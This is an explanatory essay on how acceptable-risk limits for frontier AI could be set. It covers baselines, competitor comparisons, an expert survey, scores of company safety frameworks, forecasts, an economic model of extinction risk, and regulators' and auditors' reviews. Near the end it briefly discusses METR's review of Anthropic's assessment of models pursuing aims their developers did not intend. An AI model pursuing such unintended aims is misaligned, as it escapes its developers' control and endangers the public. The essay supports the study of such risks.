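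Developers have strong incentives to decide that whatever risk they have measured is acceptable. Setting even a rough limit in advance makes this harder. Expressing limits in a common unit, such as expected deaths, also helps a company notice if it is stricter about biological risks than about cyberattacks. But a company that can no longer argue about the limit may lower its risk estimate instead. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check the estimates, or that companies ask separate assessors about separate steps of an attack, so that no one assessor controls the overall estimate.

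Another objection is that AI, like electricity, has too many uses for its developer to foresee or take responsibility for them all. Koessler and colleagues partly accept this. They think limits on developers make most sense for single events that cause large-scale harm, where no other business stands between the developer and the harm.

Other industries offer little guidance on where to set the limit. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, the acceptable limits that Koessler and colleagues cite range from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion per year. The right limit also depends on what it covers. American rocket launch regulators used to allow a risk of 30 in a million each for debris, toxic release and blast. They later replaced these with a single limit of 1 in 10,000 for all three together, about the same total.

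According to Ziosi and colleagues, AI companies' frameworks tend to judge each risk separately and often don't explain how to combine them. A model could therefore meet the limit for each risk and still carry a total risk that nobody has considered.

### Added risk and total risk

The limit in the example was on marginal risk, the difference a model makes to risk compared with a baseline. This is usually sensible, since an AI company should not be held responsible for attacks that would have happened anyway. Koessler and colleagues add that the difference should be measured in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in heart attack deaths means far more deaths than a 5% rise in shark attack deaths.

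Choosing the baseline is harder. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* distinguishes a "pre-AI" baseline, such as the technology of 2023, from a "post-AI" baseline that includes the most dangerous models already available, and finds that developers do not consistently specify which they use. Suppose a company limits added risk to 1 in 10,000 a year, and ten models are released one after another, each adding 0.8 in 10,000. Every model would pass if the company compared it with its predecessors, even though together they would add 8 in 10,000. With a 2023 baseline, only the first model would pass.

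Some companies also compare themselves with their competitors. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found explicit or implicit references to such comparisons in at least six of the 13 frameworks published by October 2025. OpenAI's framework allowed it to adjust its safeguards if another developer had a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI would do so only if this did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it promised to stay more protective than the other developer. Anthropic had a similar clause and said it would also press for regulation in the United States.

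The companies argue that guarding a second model protects hardly anyone if an attacker can use the first. This argument is good when the attacker needs only one model, but it fails for harms that grow with the number of users, such as bad advice to people in crisis, and for attackers who can combine two models with different strengths. To rely on this argument, a company would also have to know how good its competitor's safeguards are, which the competitor may keep secret. Even its own model can be hard to judge. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it applied stricter protections without having established whether the model had passed the threshold that required them.

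Williams and colleagues warn of a "boiling frog" effect, in which many small increases in risk go unnoticed. They find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to relax safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

Publishing the risk against both baselines would show the growth but not stop it, because no company controls the total. Someone with authority over all the developers would have to set an overall allowance for risk and divide it among them, as aviation regulators divided one among an aircraft's possible failures. They would also have to decide how much a new developer gets.

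### What 166 experts wanted

For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), Schuett, Choi and colleagues asked specialists in September and October 2024 how such limits should work. They invited 379 people, mostly from an expert network run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), and 166 took part. Participants rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Schuett had co-written the case for risk thresholds, and several statements were close to its recommendations.

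The experts agreed most strongly that outsiders should be able to verify whether a model exceeds a threshold (1.56), and that conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set (1.54). Their views on who should set thresholds were consistent with their concern about conflicts of interest.

| Who should set thresholds | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Panels of governments, companies, academics, civil society, affected people and others | 1.08 |
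| Governments and AI companies together | −0.03 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| AI companies for now, governments eventually | −1.03 |
| AI companies alone | −1.43 |

The least popular option is close to what the Seoul commitments produced. But a government cannot learn from the scores how to run a panel, or what to do when the companies on the panel disagree with the people at risk.

Most participants wanted several kinds of threshold for different purposes. They favoured something close to the British tolerability framework, with one level above which risk is unacceptable (1.25), a lower one below which it is broadly acceptable (0.91) and the ALARP condition in between (0.90). The EU's AI Act uses a threshold based on training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, to select models for closer scrutiny. Participants were divided over such thresholds but largely agreed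 that compute alone should not determine whether a risk is unacceptable.

Respondents also agreed that a company should examine a model more closely if it exceeds a risk threshold (1.49). The proposal to block the release automatically in that case averaged 0.00, which could mean that most respondents were neutral or that support and opposition balanced out. Private-sector respondents were less supportive than the others of deriving capability thresholds from risk thresholds (−0.08 against 0.70) and of telling an independent public body when a model exceeds a capability threshold (0.50 against 1.33).

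The public ranked fairly low among the groups that participants thought should contribute. Its input scored 0.66, compared with 1.43 for input from academic and research institutions. Participants were neutral on basing limits on the risks people accept in everyday life, the method Starr used in 1969. Some doubted that people without technical knowledge could contribute much. That doubt is fair when it comes to estimating how a model might fail, but technical knowledge does not make people better judges of how much danger their own families should face.

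The researchers also ran a public consultation on the OECD's AI website, which drew 45 participants, at least three of whom had also taken the expert survey. Anyone could take part, but the participants were not a representative sample of the public. The consultation was most useful for raising ideas the questionnaire didn't cover, such as thresholds based on how many people use a system. Neither group had to name an acceptable probability of disaster, so the study offers a lot of advice on how to set a limit but doesn't suggest what the limit should be. Schuett and colleagues also acknowledge that they never asked directly whether thresholds were appropriate, which may have implied that they were.

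### What the companies wrote down

In December 2025, researchers at the nonprofit SaferAI compared 12 companies' frameworks with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, scoring each framework against 65 criteria (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*). Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that copied its competitors' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so companies could have closed much of the shortfall by adopting practices already in use.

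All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate. Their thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Many commitments to important actions, such as pausing development, were discretionary. Seven companies scored zero on involving internal auditors.

SaferAI helped develop the ideal it scored the companies against, and someone with different priorities would weight the criteria differently. The scores also cover written commitments, and a company may be more careful in practice. But outsiders can hold a company only to what it has written. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework, but a violation will be hard to prove if the developer has promised only to act "as appropriate".

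None of this replaces asking people what risk they would accept. The public exercises involving Anthropic and OpenAI did not require participants to say what chance of catastrophe would be too high.

Companies' frameworks still differ and continue to change. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that companies differ in how they define risk tiers, how often they test, and how much room they leave between a test result and a threshold. Some commit to deleting a model's weights in the worst case, while others commit only to pausing development. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists updated thresholds for AI that automates AI research and for AI that helps develop new biological and chemical weapons. Companies need to be able to correct bad thresholds, but Stelling and colleagues found that some earlier revisions had weakened commitments without a clear justification.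 A developer also has the most reason to revise a threshold when its models are approaching it.

### Worry, forecasts and limits

These companies can learn little from opinion surveys about where a limit should be. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) compares answers from 4,260 AI researchers in 92 countries with earlier polls of the British public. Among the researchers, 87% thought the benefits of AI outweighed or balanced the risks, compared with 57% of the public in a 2023 poll by Britain's Office for National Statistics. The risks seemed greater to 9% of the researchers and 28% of the public. Both groups named the same three main harms: disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime.

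People who give the same answer about whether AI's benefits outweigh its risks may accept very different levels of risk. One researcher may think AI is worth a 5% chance of catastrophe, while another thinks the benefits outweigh the risks only because she puts that chance near zero. If both learned that the chance was 2%, the first would carry on and the second would want to stop.

The wording matters just as much in the survey's best-known result. When O'Donovan and colleagues asked what one thing most worried the researchers about AI, only 3% gave existential risk, meaning human extinction or something comparably permanent. The University College London team calls this a corrective to the emphasis on speculative risks. The result is good evidence about priorities, but someone whose greatest worry is misinformation could still consider a 1% chance of extinction intolerable. The fieldwork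 also dates from mid-2024, and only 7.6% of those invited started the questionnaire.

In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public for *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. One question asked how likely it is that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median answer was 35% among the public, 62% among experts and 70% among superforecasters. These are predictions, and a lower prediction does not mean a greater willingness to accept the event. The 11-country survey that found majorities for an independent AI authority measured support for rules, which differs from both predicted risk and acceptable risk.

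Researchers could adapt the Chinese and Korean surveys about self-driving cars to ask about a limit. They could describe several levels of yearly risk, randomly vary the benefits that come with them, and ask which combinations people would accept. Many would probably answer that no risk of catastrophe is acceptable. Researchers could then ask those people what they would accept in exchange for a lower risk, such as a cancer drug arriving five years later. Small probabilities would be even harder to judge than they were with cars, because nobody has experienced the difference between a 1 in 10,000 and a 1 in a million chance of a global disaster.

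O'Donovan and colleagues object to surveys that ask researchers for the probability of extinction, partly because a single number doesn't show how uncertain people are. The objection is weaker for surveys that ask people what risk to their own lives they would accept. Everyone has some authority on that question, even though nobody is an authority on when AI might cause a catastrophe.

### How much risk could growth justify?

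In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones asks how much danger a sensible society would accept in exchange for economic growth. In his simplest model, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year but carries a 1% chance of human extinction each year. Society can stop using it at any time, which ends both the growth and the risk.

Let *g* be the growth rate, *δ* the yearly risk, *c* consumption and *u*(*c*) the wellbeing it gives. After *T* years, consumption has multiplied by *e*^(*gT*) and the chance that humanity has survived is *e*^(−*δT*). Another year of AI adds about *g* × *c* × *u*′(*c*) to wellbeing, where *u*′(*c*) is the value of a little more consumption. It also puts *u*(*c*) at risk with probability *δ*. Continuing is therefore worthwhile as long as

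*u*(*c*) / (*c* × *u*′(*c*)) < *g*/*δ*.

The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, which Jones puts at about 6 for the United States today. With these numbers the right side is 10, so society should start using AI. As people get richer, they value survival more relative to extra consumption, and they should stop using AI when the value of a year of life reaches 10.

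How soon that happens depends on how quickly the benefit of extra consumption shrinks, which economists describe with a number called *γ*. If *γ* is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. If it is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and if it is 3, a quarter as much.

| *γ* | Years of AI before stopping | Consumption at the end | Total risk of extinction accepted |
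|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.6 times | 4.4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.3 times | 2.4% |

Economists commonly use values throughout this range, so a choice that looks technical can change the acceptable chance of extinction from one in three to one in 40. The yearly risk matters even more. If it were 2% instead of 1%, *g*/*δ* would be 5, below the starting value of 6, and society should not use AI at all, whatever the value of *γ*.

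Jones found that people should accept much more risk if AI also lengthens their lives, because the value of extra years of life falls more slowly than the value of extra consumption. In an extreme case, a person who cared only about herself and valued every year equally would accept up to a 50% chance of immediate extinction to double the years she had left.

The model has a single representative person, so it doesn't address who may accept the risk on behalf of others. It implies that poorer people should tolerate more risk than richer people because they benefit more from growth. But extinction would kill everyone, so countries could not each choose their own level of risk. The calculation is most useful for testing arguments. For example, anyone who claims that the economic benefits justify a 10% chance of extinction can use it to work out how much growth, and what value of *γ*, the claim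 requires.

### Comparing a forecast with a British limit

The experts' forecast of 62% looks very high beside the limits in other industries. It is equivalent to a constant risk of about 4% a year over the roughly 24.5 years from mid-2026 to the end of 2050. That is nearly 200 times Britain's criterion for an accident that kills 50 or more people at a major industrial site, which is 1 in 5,000 a year, or 0.02%.

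The British figure, however, applies to one site, while the forecast covers all the AI in the world. Britain has about 1,400 major hazard sites. If every one of them were exactly at the limit, the country could expect 0.28 such accidents a year, and the chance of at least one would be about 24%, six times the forecast for AI. Actual sites are mostly much safer than that, but the example shows how much higher the risk is when all sources of danger are counted rather than just one.

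The forecast and the British criterion also cover different events. A cyberattack that cost $100 billion and killed nobody would count only in the forecast. This could matter a great deal, because forecasters most often expected such events to come from cyberattacks and from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. They also included military systems, which no industrial safety limit covers. The 62% is also a panel's median opinion, while a chemical plant's operator can at least start from the failure rates of valves and tanks.

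A fairer comparison uses the risk to one person. HSE's ceiling for a member of the public is 1 in 10,000 a year. The forecasters also estimated the chance of an AI-related catastrophe in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. If AI progresses rapidly, the median expert put this at 5% by 2050, or about 0.21% a year. At least a tenth of people would die, so the average person's risk is at least 0.021% a year, or about 1 in 4,800, which is about twice HSE's ceiling. If AI progresses slowly, the median was 1%, which gives a risk of about 1 in 24,000 a year for the average person. This is below the ceiling but some 40 times the level HSE calls broadly acceptable.

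This calculation covers all developers together and assumes that the risk is the same each year. It also has all the weaknesses of expert elicitation for events that have never happened. But it counts deaths on both sides of the comparison, and it suggests that the less likely catastrophe matters far more than the event in the headline. An event that killed exactly 50 people, with a 4% chance of happening each year, would add an annual risk of death of about 1 in 4 billion for the average person in the world.

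### Who decides now

In the European Union, developers of the most capable models can follow a code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. The code requires them to send their frameworks to the EU's AI Office and to apply criteria for deciding whether a risk is acceptable. Ziosi and colleagues explain that the criteria must include a safety margin to allow for models that become more capable after testing, tests that fail to bring out everything a model can do, and users who get round the safeguards.

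In the example with models A and B, a margin might mean requiring safeguards that stop 90% of attempts when the estimate implies that 75% is enough. But 90% would still not be enough if the estimate were ten times too low. The code leaves companies to propose the criteria, and Ziosi and colleagues found that companies often omit the margin. But a regulator can ask a company to justify its criteria, which the Seoul commitments did not provide for.

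Governments can also intervene without a published threshold. On 12 June 2026 the US government used an export-control directive to suspend foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, after their release. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, which had closed two days earlier, the median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030.

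Developers still make most of the decisions, and outsiders review some of them afterwards. In October 2026 the evaluator METR published one such review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Anthropic had concluded that, as of July, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, where models pursue aims their developers did not intend. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models were not capable enough to do such harm. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called its report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". The conclusion may therefore not hold for the next model if it is more capable.

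Anthropic had the right to veto the first review but removed nothing from it. The reviewers worked only from the company's internal version of the report. METR got much more access for a second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which concerned AI that speeds up AI research. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. So even extensive private data did not settle whether they had crossed this capability threshold.

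Readers cannot easily judge this for themselves. In the accompanying study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers move faster. That may be a good reason, but the public has to trust METR's reading of evidence that only METR and Anthropic have seen.

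Outside checks are about to become more common in the United States. Reuters reported on 3 December 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. The agreement carries out the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. An auditor could use such standards to check whether a company tests its models and keeps to its own thresholds, but would need a separate limit on risk to judge whether those thresholds are strict enough.
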